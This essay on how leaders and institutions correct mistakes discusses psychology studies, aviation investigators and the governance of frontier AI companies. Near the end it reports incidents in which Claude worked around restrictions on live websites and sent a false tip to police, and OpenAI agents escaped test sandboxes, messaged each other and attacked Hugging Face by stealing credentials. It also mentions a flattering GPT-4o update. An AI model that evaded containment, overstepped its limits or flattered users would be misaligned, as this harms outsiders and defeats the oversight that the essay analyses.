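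These controls guard against errors by subordinates but not by the president, who needs nobody else's approval. They also mean that an attack that kills the leader could prevent any retaliation. Eisenhower therefore gave some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies, and British prime ministers write sealed letters of instruction to their submarine commanders. A commander who opens one may have no way to learn whether the prime minister would still give the same order.

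## How leaders notice and reverse mistakes

The people running the Iraq war heard and rejected General Shinseki's estimate of how many soldiers an occupation would need. Better reporting would not have changed their minds. Leaders may ignore a correct warning because they are too sure of their own judgment, or because they made the original decision and don't want to admit a mistake. Psychologists have studied both causes, though usually with students in the role of leader.

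### Power and advice

In the standard experiment on advice, people estimate a number, see an adviser's estimate, and revise their own. Someone who guesses $30,000, hears $40,000 and settles on $33,000 has moved 30 percent of the way, so the advice had a weight of 0.3. If neither person knows more than the other, moving halfway usually helps, because the two errors often partly cancel. Most people move less than that. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets and found that people moved 32 percent of the way toward advisers who seemed poor and 48 percent toward those who seemed good.

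Power seems to make people listen even less. In *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (2011), See, Morrison and colleagues asked 254 adults to estimate the value of the coins in three jars. Participants then wrote about a time they had power over others, a time they lacked it, or, in the control group, their recent meals. Everyone then saw advice that was correct to the nearest dollar, though they didn't know this. Those who recalled having power gave the advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who recalled lacking it and 0.26 for the control group. They were also more confident, although their first guesses were no more accurate.

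In another experiment, 126 students estimated university tuition fees and received advice from earlier participants, who were often wrong. The high-power group's final estimates were off by $10,015 on average, and the low-power group's by $8,748. This is the paper's main evidence that power makes people less accurate, but it is fairly weak, because a gap at least that large would occur about 9 percent of the time even if power had no effect. See and colleagues also surveyed 208 people who were about to start business school, most of whom still had jobs. Those who said they had more power at work were slightly less open to input, according to their coworkers.

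Tost, Gino and Larrick reported much larger effects in *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking* (2012). In their first experiment, people who had recalled having power completely ignored the advice in 66 percent of their judgments, compared with 34 percent in the control group. In the third experiment, the researchers told some participants that their adviser had been among the top 5 percent of earlier performers. The high-power group ignored this expert 56 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for the low-power group. The researchers concluded that powerful people compete with experts instead of learning from them. In a fourth experiment, powerful participants paid more attention to expertise if they had been led to feel cooperative toward the adviser.

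There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. Lee, Mao and Paulus report in *Harvard Revokes Tenure From Francesca Gino* that the university dismissed Gino in May 2025, after its business school found that she had committed academic misconduct. Gino says she is innocent, and this paper is not one of the four in which investigators at the blog Data Colada alleged fraud. But she was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments, according to Many Co-Authors, a project in which her collaborators report who handled the data for their joint papers. The effects are also suspiciously large. Both teams used a similar writing exercise and jars of coins, but the gap in the weight of advice between the high-power and low-power groups was 0.49 in Tost and colleagues' second experiment and 0.09 in See and colleagues' version.

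*Power and overconfident decision-making* (Fast, Sivanathan and colleagues, 2012) reports five experiments in which power led people to make overconfident decisions that lost them money. Besides using written memories, the researchers measured people's power at work in one experiment and assigned them to powerful or powerless roles in another. The effect disappeared when powerful participants came to doubt their competence in the role.

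No outside team seems to have repeated any of these three sets of experiments on a large scale. The writing exercise, which Khademi, Schmid Mast and Zehnder (2021) call probably the most widely used technique of its kind, has a mixed record. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* lists one attempt to replicate the related finding that power makes people worse at seeing another person's perspective, and the attempt failed. Lammers and his co-authors suggest that the exercise works only if the memory of power comes to mind easily. Power probably makes people somewhat worse at listening, but having people remember power for a few minutes can't show how large the effect is in someone who has run a company for 20 years.

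### Escalating commitment

The psychologist Barry Staw studied what people do after their own decision has gone badly. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), 240 business students played an executive who allocated research money at a company with two divisions. Half of them chose which division would receive the first $10 million, and the other half learned that a predecessor had chosen. They then read that the chosen division had done well or badly over the next five years, and split another $20 million between the two. Students who had made the first choice and seen it fail gave that division about $13 million. The other three groups gave it between $8 million and $10 million.

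People invest more in a failing decision when they are responsible for it, apparently to prove that they were right. Staw called this escalating commitment. Persisting isn't always a mistake, since a struggling division may need money more than a successful one. But that is equally true when a predecessor made the original decision, so it can't explain why people invested more when they were responsible.

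Experiments on escalation have replicated better than those on power, but the record is still mixed. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) found little sign of escalation in a series of marketing decisions, but a meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues (2012) supports the effect of personal responsibility overall. There is also evidence from real companies. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed California banks for nine years and found that the banks wrote off more bad loans after senior managers left. Managers can also lose their jobs because of bad loans, so the departures may not explain all of the increase.

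Leaders may also have good reason to fear admitting a mistake. Staw and Ross (1980) asked people to rate administrators who either stuck to one policy or tried several in turn. People gave better ratings to those who stuck to one policy, especially if it eventually worked. A leader who expects to be judged this way can benefit from waiting for a failing policy to recover, even if the organization would be better off dropping it.

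### Powerful chief executives in downturns

An industry downturn tests whether a chief executive can change a strategy that no longer works. Powerful chief executives might do better because they can act quickly, or worse because nobody challenges them. *CEO Power and Firm Performance under Pressure* (2016) compared them with other chief executives when conditions in their industry deteriorated. Downturns are useful for this comparison because a single chief executive rarely causes one.

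Powerful chief executives did significantly worse in all four settings the researchers examined: innovative companies, companies whose boards had little expertise in related industries, competitive industries, and industries that give managers a lot of discretion. In these settings, a lot depends on the chief executive's judgment, or good advice is hard to get. The study was not about AI, but its result is a warning for frontier AI companies, which are innovative, face strong competition and give their leaders wide discretion.

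Adams and colleagues found no such harm, but they averaged results over eight years and could have missed it. However, the chief executives' power, unlike the downturns, arose within the companies, and companies that give one person a lot of power may differ in other ways that also make a downturn harder for them.

### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Some organizations try to make leaders reconsider by appointing a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the preferred plan. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared this with sincere disagreement in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). Groups discussed a legal case about compensation for an injury. In some groups, one member sincerely held a minority view. In others, the experimenters assigned a member to argue for that view. They tried three versions of the role, which differed in what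 the group knew about the advocate's real opinion. Groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with any version of the devil's advocate.

In a related study that year, Nemeth's team found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for their original position. One likely reason is that people don't expect to change an advocate's mind or live with the advocate's disagreement afterwards. They can listen politely, feel they have considered the other side, and go ahead.

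An appointed critic can still be better than none. Schwenk (1990) combined earlier experiments and found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than when they simply received an expert's recommendation. An organization can't produce sincere dissenters on demand and can only avoid punishing those it has. If leaders have made dissent dangerous, the critic they appointed may be the only one left.

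Israel's military intelligence directorate has had a devil's-advocate unit since the surprise attack by Egypt and Syria in 1973. Kuperwasser (2007), a former head of the directorate's research division, describes it in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*. Experienced officers write papers that challenge the prevailing assessment and send them directly to the director of military intelligence and other senior decision-makers, so the analysts they criticize can't block them. But the recipients don't have to change anything and face no penalty for setting a paper aside.

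Before Hamas attacked on October 7, 2023, Israeli leaders widely assumed that it was deterred and did not want a major war. According to Israeli press reports, the head of military intelligence's devil's advocate unit sent out several papers in the preceding weeks that questioned this assumption. The prevailing assessment didn't change, and the attack killed about 1,200 people.

Sincere dissent also failed. In July 2023, an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence unit warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched an attack plan Israel had obtained, the New York Times reported later that year. A colonel praised her work but dismissed the scenario as "totally imaginative". Sincere dissent may make a group think harder, as it did in Nemeth's experiments, but the analyst still had no power over the colonel.

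A permanent devil's advocate is also easy to dismiss because it is usually wrong. If a unit warned of an attack every month and one came every ten years, 119 of its 120 warnings would be false alarms. Leaders would reasonably learn to discount its warnings, including the correct one. It would help if the unit estimated the probability of an attack and listed the precautions worth taking at that probability, so that leaders could act on a warning even if they thought it was probably false.

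### Independent accident investigators

Critics have a stronger position in aviation. Under international rules, countries investigate serious accidents to prevent future ones, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, and it is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines and aircraft. Without this separation, an agency that had approved a faulty design would be investigating its own decision, like Staw's students reviewing their own investments.

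The NTSB can't order anyone to make changes, but the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, must answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. The NTSB publishes each recommendation and tracks the response. Refusing carries no legal penalty, but it leaves a public record that reporters and members of Congress can find after a later crash. The NTSB says that recipients adopt more than 80 percent of its recommendations.

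Regulators can take more than a decade to adopt a safety recommendation. In 1996 a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 and killed all 230 people on board. The NTSB asked the FAA that December to require less flammable tanks, but the FAA didn't issue its final rule until 2008.

A regulator can also fail to act on its own analysis. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, FAA analysts estimated that the model would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed its faulty software. The FAA had told pilots how to respond to the fault, and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing redesigned the software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people. China's regulator grounded the model the next day and many others followed, but the FAA didn't ground it until two days after China did. Passengers in other countries were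 safer because their regulators didn't need the FAA's permission.

This system would be difficult to copy for most decisions by governments and companies. A plane crash is impossible to hide, leaves wreckage and flight recorders, and is a failure everyone recognizes. A bad strategy may take years to fail, and its supporters can blame the economy. The method seems better suited to AI incidents that leave detailed logs, provided investigators can get the logs without the company's consent.

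### Removing the leader

If a leader rejects every warning, the remaining option is to replace the leader. Voters can do this at an election and directors at a board meeting, while a fixed term removes the leader automatically when it ends.

Replacing a leader can help even if the new one is no wiser, because the successor didn't make the failing decision and loses nothing by reversing it. This would explain why the California banks wrote off more bad loans after their managers left. Weisbach (1995) similarly found that companies were more likely to sell acquisitions at a loss around the time they changed chief executives.

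Organizations usually remove a failing leader late, because people need evidence of failure before they act. The retailer J.C. Penney hired Ron Johnson, who had built Apple's chain of stores, to modernize its stores. He abolished most of its discounts without testing the change first. *Powerful CEOs don't take advice from others* (Caeldries, 2013) reports that sales fell by 25 percent in a year and the company lost $985 million. The board dismissed him after 17 months. A board may also be unable to enforce a dismissal. OpenAI's board removed its chief executive in 2023, but he returned within days.

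Fixed terms remove leaders without requiring anyone to prove that they have failed. This is a considerable advantage, because Easterly and Pennings showed that even with years of growth figures, people can rarely tell whether a national leader is any good. But fixed terms remove good leaders as readily as bad ones, and they don't help correct a serious mistake made in the first year.

### Shares with extra votes

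Many technology founders have made themselves almost impossible to remove by giving their own shares extra votes. Suppose a founder owns 10 percent of a company's shares and other investors own the rest. If the founder's shares carry ten votes each and the others carry one, the founder has 100 of every 190 votes, or about 53 percent, and can choose the board. If the founder made a bad decision, the other shareholders would bear 90 percent of the loss but couldn't replace the founder.

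Founders argue that extra votes protect them from impatient investors while they build something that takes years to pay off. Evidence suggests that founders are often worth protecting. Fahlenbrach (2009) found that an investor who bought shares in companies run by their founders would have beaten the market benchmark by 8.3 percent a year between 1993 and 2002, or by 4.4 percent after allowing for other differences between the companies. Most of this advantage may come from the founders' ability and motivation, which don't depend on extra votes.

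The benefits of extra votes seem to fade as companies age. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, compared companies with two classes of shares to similar companies with one. Investors valued the two-class companies more highly when they went public, but this premium disappeared after roughly six to nine years and then became a discount. Kim and Michaely (2019), in *Sticking around Too Long?*, found that older companies with unequal votes also fell behind in profit margins, innovation and labor productivity.

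A founder's original idea may suit the market for several years and then stop suiting it. Shareholders with ordinary voting power could then replace the founder, but those with few votes have to wait for the founder to agree. These studies don't measure errors directly, and founders who choose extra votes may differ from those who don't. But a fixed difference between the two groups doesn't easily explain the pattern over time, because it should be visible from the start.

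Some companies limit a founder's control with a sunset clause, which turns the founder's extra-vote shares into ordinary ones after a set number of years unless shareholders vote to keep them. The founder is protected during the years when protection seems most useful. The company has to adopt the clause before it goes public, because a founder who already controls the vote has little reason to accept one later.

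### Whether one person can correct faster

Leaders with concentrated authority can reverse decisions faster than leaders who need others' approval, which can matter a lot when a mistake does more damage every day. The United States banned alcohol nationally in January 1920, and the ban soon produced widespread smuggling and organized crime. Repeal required two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and it took until December 1933. A dictator could have ended the ban in a day. China dropped most of its zero-covid restrictions within weeks in late 2022, without needing a legislative majority or a court's approval. A founder can cancel a product without negotiating with the executives who built it.

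In September 2011 Reed Hastings, the co-founder and chief executive of Netflix, announced that the company would move its DVD rentals to a separate service called Qwikster. Customers, already angry about a price increase, hated the idea. Hastings canceled the plan after three weeks, faster than most committees would have reversed a major strategy.

But Hastings wrote in *No Rules Rules* (2020) that dozens of his managers had thought the plan was a mistake and said nothing, partly because he had so often been right before. A group more skeptical of him might have stopped Qwikster before Netflix announced it. He reversed the decision quickly because customers complained publicly and canceled their subscriptions, which no subordinate could hide from him.

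Concentrated authority corrects mistakes faster only if it loses less time recognizing them than it saves reversing them. Before reversing a mistake, a leader must learn of the failure, accept that it is a failure, and be able to survive admitting it. Suppose each of these conditions has an independent 50 percent chance of being met in any given year. All three will then be met in one year out of eight on average, so the leader will take an average of eight years to order a reversal, even if the order takes effect overnight. A legislature that takes two years to notice the problem and another three to debate it will finish sooner.

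Leaders are most likely to notice and reverse a mistake when the failure is obvious to everyone. Saddam Hussein reformed his army after losing territory, and Reed Hastings changed course at Netflix after losing customers. Leaders are least likely to do so when the evidence comes from subordinates, or when critics have already taken a position. After Mao purged Peng Dehuai, for example, he could not abandon the Great Leap Forward without conceding that Peng had been right.

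Protection from removal can both help and hinder leaders in correcting mistakes. A founder with a majority of the votes can admit a mistake without losing the company, so in principle secure leaders should find it easier to change course than leaders who might lose their jobs. But secure leaders also have less need to look for mistakes and can more safely ignore those that others point out. Evidence from older companies with unequal voting rights suggests that, over time, this second effect usually outweighs the first. By contrast, a dictator who expects to be overthrown after any sign of weakness has strong reason to find out what is going wrong but may not dare to admit it.

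## Who can overrule the leaders of frontier AI companies

Ordinary investors cannot replace the leaders of most frontier AI companies, because founders hold most of the votes. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls more than half of the votes with less than 15 percent of the shares. SpaceX, which has owned Elon Musk's AI company xAI since February 2026, gave Musk shares with extra votes before it went public in June. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's seven co-founders obtained a majority at their company in November 2026. OpenAI has no controlling founder, but a nonprofit foundation chooses its board.

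Shareholder votes matter mainly because they elect the board, which in most companies can dismiss the chief executive. The table shows who could overrule the leaders of these five companies in late 2026.

| Company | Who can remove the chief executive | Who can stop a model's release | How independent they are | What they can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board, which the OpenAI Foundation appoints | Management, or the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | All but two of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board | The Foundation has a right of access to research, models and employees |
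| Anthropic | The board; a trust elects four of its seven members | Management, or the board | The trustees own no shares and choose their own successors | Directors can see company records; trustees often attend board meetings |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's chief executive and board | Google's executives and internal safety councils | The councils consist of employees; Page and Brin can replace the board | The councils see test results; the board depends mostly on management's reports |
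| Meta | The board, but Zuckerberg can replace its members | Zuckerberg and his executives | Most directors are outsiders, but they need his votes | The board depends mostly on management's reports |
| SpaceX | In practice, only Musk | Musk and his executives | Directors need Musk's votes | The board depends mostly on management's reports |

### Altman's dismissal and return

In November 2023 a nonprofit board had full control of OpenAI. Four of its six members decided to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and announced on November 17 that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Investors had no say in the decision, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, learned of it shortly before the public did.

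Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. They may have believed in Altman, but many also stood to lose money, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Within five days of his firing, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

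OpenAI's board had an undisputed right to dismiss Sam Altman, but it couldn't run the company without the staff. It gave employees almost no evidence for its accusation, so they had little reason to risk their jobs to support its decision. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that the board itself had been poorly informed and had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.

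OpenAI's staff got Altman's dismissal reversed in less than a week, but it is hard to tell whether they corrected the old board's mistake or blocked a sound decision by the only people who had the authority to make it. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. OpenAI published only a summary of these findings.

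Employees have the power to overrule a board when they are hard to replace and a competitor is ready to hire them all. They are less likely to use it against a popular chief executive, even one who is making a serious mistake.

### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

When OpenAI changed its structure in October 2025, its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the for-profit company OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time.

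Other shareholders have a more limited power to remove directors. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the original plan, explains that a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove a director, but that the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. A Foundation with 26 percent of the votes could not block a removal by itself, but a removal it opposed would need about 90 percent of the remaining votes (66.7 / 74). The Foundation would then choose the replacement.

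The Foundation's control is weaker than it looks, because its directors and the company's are nearly the same people. For most of the first year, everyone on the Foundation's board except the computer scientist Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board, including Altman. To replace the company's directors, they would have had to replace themselves. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman. A second board catches more errors only if its members judge independently of the first, which is unlikely when the two boards have almost the same members.

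Under OpenAI's 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures or halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Kolter chairs the committee, which could only make recommendations when OpenAI (2024) created it. Altman was a member at first but left later that year. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' profits.

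The committee has used this power. In *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's departure from its nonprofit origins, Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model. He said that its requests for more information had caused delays on many other occasions, and that nobody had resisted its decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a later report by the same coalition, welcomes this but notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee intervened. The testimony is good evidence that people outside management can delay OpenAI's models, but it doesn't show what would happen if the committee tried to cancel an important one.

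The committee may also have less access to information in practice than its formal rights suggest. The company must give the Foundation access to its research, models and employees, but someone has to know what to ask for. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has anyone working full-time on overseeing the company. OpenAI has not published the document that defines the committee's authority in detail.

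Some directors may also have reasons to go easy on the company. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in 2026, run businesses that are prominent OpenAI customers. The Foundation will receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, so a delay might look expensive.

The Foundation later appointed Paul Christiano to its board and the safety committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, helped develop the method of training models from human feedback, and founded the Alignment Research Center. He will attend meetings of the company's board as a non-voting observer. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he remains an adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

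Christiano's appointment gives the committee a second member with deep technical knowledge and no seat on the company's board. The agreements required a second such director within a year. But he is an additional director, so the existing directors who also sit on the company's board still do.

The two attorneys general provide a check that doesn't depend on Altman or the directors. They can go to court if the Foundation neglects its duties, for example by letting a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. OpenAI's executives must be available to meet them every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. But the attorneys general can also relax the agreements. A critic quoted in Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to because its structure was making it hard to go public.

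### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic divided the power to choose its board between a trust and its founders. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and are supposed to consider the public's interests alongside those of investors.

The company's final prospectus, from November 2026, settled how the trust and the founders divide control of the board. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the trust elects four of the seven directors and a general shareholder vote elects the other three. The seven co-founders jointly own one special share that carries 50.1 percent of the general vote, so they can choose all three. The trust can also remove the directors it elected, according to the preliminary prospectus from October (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

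On paper, the four directors the trust elects can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president and board chair, hold two of the other three seats. If all three of those directors opposed the dismissal, the trust's four would have to be unanimous. Four directors who each independently recognize a serious failure 80 percent of the time would all recognize it only 41 percent of the time (0.8^4). If the third of the other directors also judged independently and with the same accuracy, at least four of the five would recognize the failure 74 percent of the time.

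A vacancy can therefore matter a great deal. In early October 2026, one of the trust's four seats had been empty since May (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*), which left three directors on each side. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, which he presumably would have in a vote on his own job.

Anthropic's trustees are more separate from management than the directors of OpenAI's Foundation. Weinberg and Pau report that the trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year but receive no shares. The existing trustees choose new ones after notifying the board's nominating committee. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article published by KSL, notes that Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely. In August 2026 one of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar,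 left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that he did anything improper, but a trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason not to antagonize its leaders.

Anthropic disclosed the trust's terms only when it prepared to go public. On October 22, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust could block important decisions under unpublished rules. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its preliminary prospectus, as Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) describes.

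The power of Anthropic's trustees to block decisions seems to be mostly indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing explicitly denies them authority over strategy or daily management. The earlier charter required the company to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Trustees who objected could then try to stop the transfer through the directors they had elected. If the company released a dangerous model, the trustees would probably also have to work through the board, which takes time.

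Critics have long suspected that investors could get rid of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that stockholders could apparently overrule the trust under terms the company had not published. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the trust's lawyers had written that changing it against the trustees' wishes took a supermajority of stockholders, and that the required supermajority would grow over time. Reports before the public offering put it at 85 percent.

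The 85 percent figure is a poor guide to the company now, because ordinary shareholders together have only 49.9 percent of the general vote and could not reach even half without the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees received a special class of stock that can vote only on certain matters, and they lose it if they join a competitor.

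This arrangement resembles what happened at OpenAI in 2023, except that the employees' power is formal. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei, the other founders could appeal to the staff, and the two groups could try to overrule the trust. If the founders wanted to remove the trust for a bad reason, they would need to persuade the employees. The trust's power therefore depends on how many employees share its concerns, and it is weakest when the founders and staff are making the same mistake, which is when an independent check would be most useful.

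Control of Anthropic is less concentrated in one person than control of Zuckerberg's or Musk's companies. Amodei owns only about 2 percent of the company, and he needs other founders to agree with him. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that if a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to use their special share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. Four founders who agree can therefore outvote all the investors, but if no four agree, the investors decide. The seven founders started the company together and may share many assumptions, however, so they are unlikely to be as independent as seven strangers.

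The founders' share expires once fewer than three founders have been in their joint company for 90 days in a row. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the board elected each year. Staggered terms make a hostile takeover harder, but they also slow shareholders who want to replace a board that is making mistakes.

Anthropic's overseers have less technical knowledge than OpenAI's. At the time of the October filing, the four trustees were a global health executive, a national security expert, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. The two members of the board's safety and risk committee were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. People with these backgrounds can judge whether managers are being evasive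 or taking foolish financial risks, but they may need outside experts to tell them whether a safety test is meaningful.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX

For years after Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's leaders negotiated for more autonomy, including an independent legal structure that would keep powerful AI out of a single company's control. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Google DeepMind now has internal councils that review the safety and ethics of its work. Their members understand the technology, but they are employees, and the executives whose plans they review can overrule them.

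Alphabet's size could help it correct errors made by its AI division, Google DeepMind. Its chief executive can replace the division's head without a shareholder vote, and is probably less attached to the division's past decisions than the people who made them. But the chief executive also wants better models for Google's other products, and so is not a disinterested supervisor.

Outsiders on Meta's Oversight Board can reverse the company's decisions to remove or keep individual posts, but they have no authority over the release of AI models. Meta said in its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) that it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce. Meta's own leaders decide whether a model meets that description.

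Musk's xAI began as a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit, but gave up that status in 2024. In January 2026, people used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualized images of real people without their consent. The company tightened its restrictions after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok and several other governments began investigations. When nobody inside a company can overrule its leader, a government may be the only body that can. Governments also make mistakes and have their own interests, as in the US government's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of the company's models.

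Zuckerberg and Musk can withdraw a model immediately if they decide releasing it was a mistake, without having to persuade founders, trustees or a foundation. The evidence that extra votes help young companies more than old ones suggests this freedom becomes less useful as a founder's original judgment goes out of date.

### How three errors came to light

None of these formal powers seems to have been decisive when OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. OpenAI's account doesn't describe any intervention by its board. The company's ordinary managers could correct the error because the failure was public and the fix was easy.

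Anthropic took much longer to deal with an error that almost nobody could see. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), it disclosed that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, including on some sites that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

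In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The website's operators marked the tip as spam, which limited the harm but also meant the recipients had no reason to trace the message and complain to Anthropic. The company took about two months to detect and report the tip, and the police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

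The underlying decision was to give models live internet access during tests. This had a benefit, since a model may behave differently on an imitation of the internet. But it failed by Anthropic's own aims, because the tests were supposed to reveal dangerous behavior without letting it affect outsiders. Once Anthropic understood the problem, it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Reversing the decision was probably easier than withdrawing a product that customers were paying for. Most of the delay came before Anthropic understood the problem, because nobody was examining the record of a model's action closely enough.

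Anthropic described the impact as minimal. That may be right for the false tip, but a company that judges the seriousness of its own mistakes has a conflict of interest. But Anthropic did publish an embarrassing report that outsiders could use against it, weeks before it went public. A company that punished staff for finding such cases would have less to disclose and look safer.

OpenAI had a more serious failure the same summer. According to Not For Private Gain, which relies heavily on OpenAI's own disclosures, AI agents in training and testing had found ways to reach the internet from supposedly closed environments. An OpenAI team noticed in May that separate agents were exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant. On June 27 staff linked suspicious activity to a particular evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal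 server on July 4, OpenAI patched it and resumed its tests three days later.

Around 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They stole credentials and copied private code. OpenAI didn't realize that its models were responsible until a week later, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI has since slowed some of its training and promised new safeguards, and the safety committee is overseeing its investigation.

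In this case people inside the company had seen several warning signs, so the failure was mainly one of judgment. Each sign probably looked like a technical nuisance, and the signs are easier to connect now that the outcome is known. Still, staff who had decided to let an evaluation continue were poorly placed to notice that their decision was failing. Not For Private Gain says that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the safety committee heard about the earlier incidents.

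The false tip and the Hugging Face attack both arose from the companies' own tests or internal use, not from a decision to release a model. A committee whose clearest power is to halt releases may therefore act too late, or never learn that a decision was needed. To catch such errors, overseers would need regular reports on how a company tests and uses its models internally, as well as on what it plans to sell.

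### Outside reviewers

Some AI companies let outside experts examine their safety claims. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a report in which Anthropic argued that, as of July, misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because Anthropic's models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. METR gave little credit to the company's safeguards or training.

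METR's agreement with the report's conclusion is a much weaker endorsement than it might seem. If limited capabilities are the main reason for confidence, a better model can remove that reason without anyone making a new mistake. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic showed METR but withheld from the public version also led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

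METR's review covered one section of one report and described the situation in July, about three months before METR published the review. A new model can become the most capable in that time. METR also depends on companies for access and cannot order them to do anything. American aviation regulators must answer accident investigators' recommendations within 90 days, but no comparable general rule requires AI companies to answer METR.

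Outside reviews can lead to changes. METR found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of the AI agents it uses internally, and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring. A company risks its reputation if it invites reviewers and then publicly ignores them, but it can avoid that risk by not inviting any when it expects a bad review.

### Employees who report dangers

Boards, attorneys general and outside reviewers all depend on information from inside the company. Employees can supply it unless they are too afraid of the consequences. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the requirement after the news site Vox reported it. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.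 They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers of AI don't involve breaking the law.

California partly closed this gap with SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026. It bars frontier AI companies from punishing certain employees for telling the authorities, or a responsible person inside the company, about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large companies must also provide an anonymous channel for reports, give each person who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the problem, and share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an executive is the subject of a report, the company does not have to share it with that executive.

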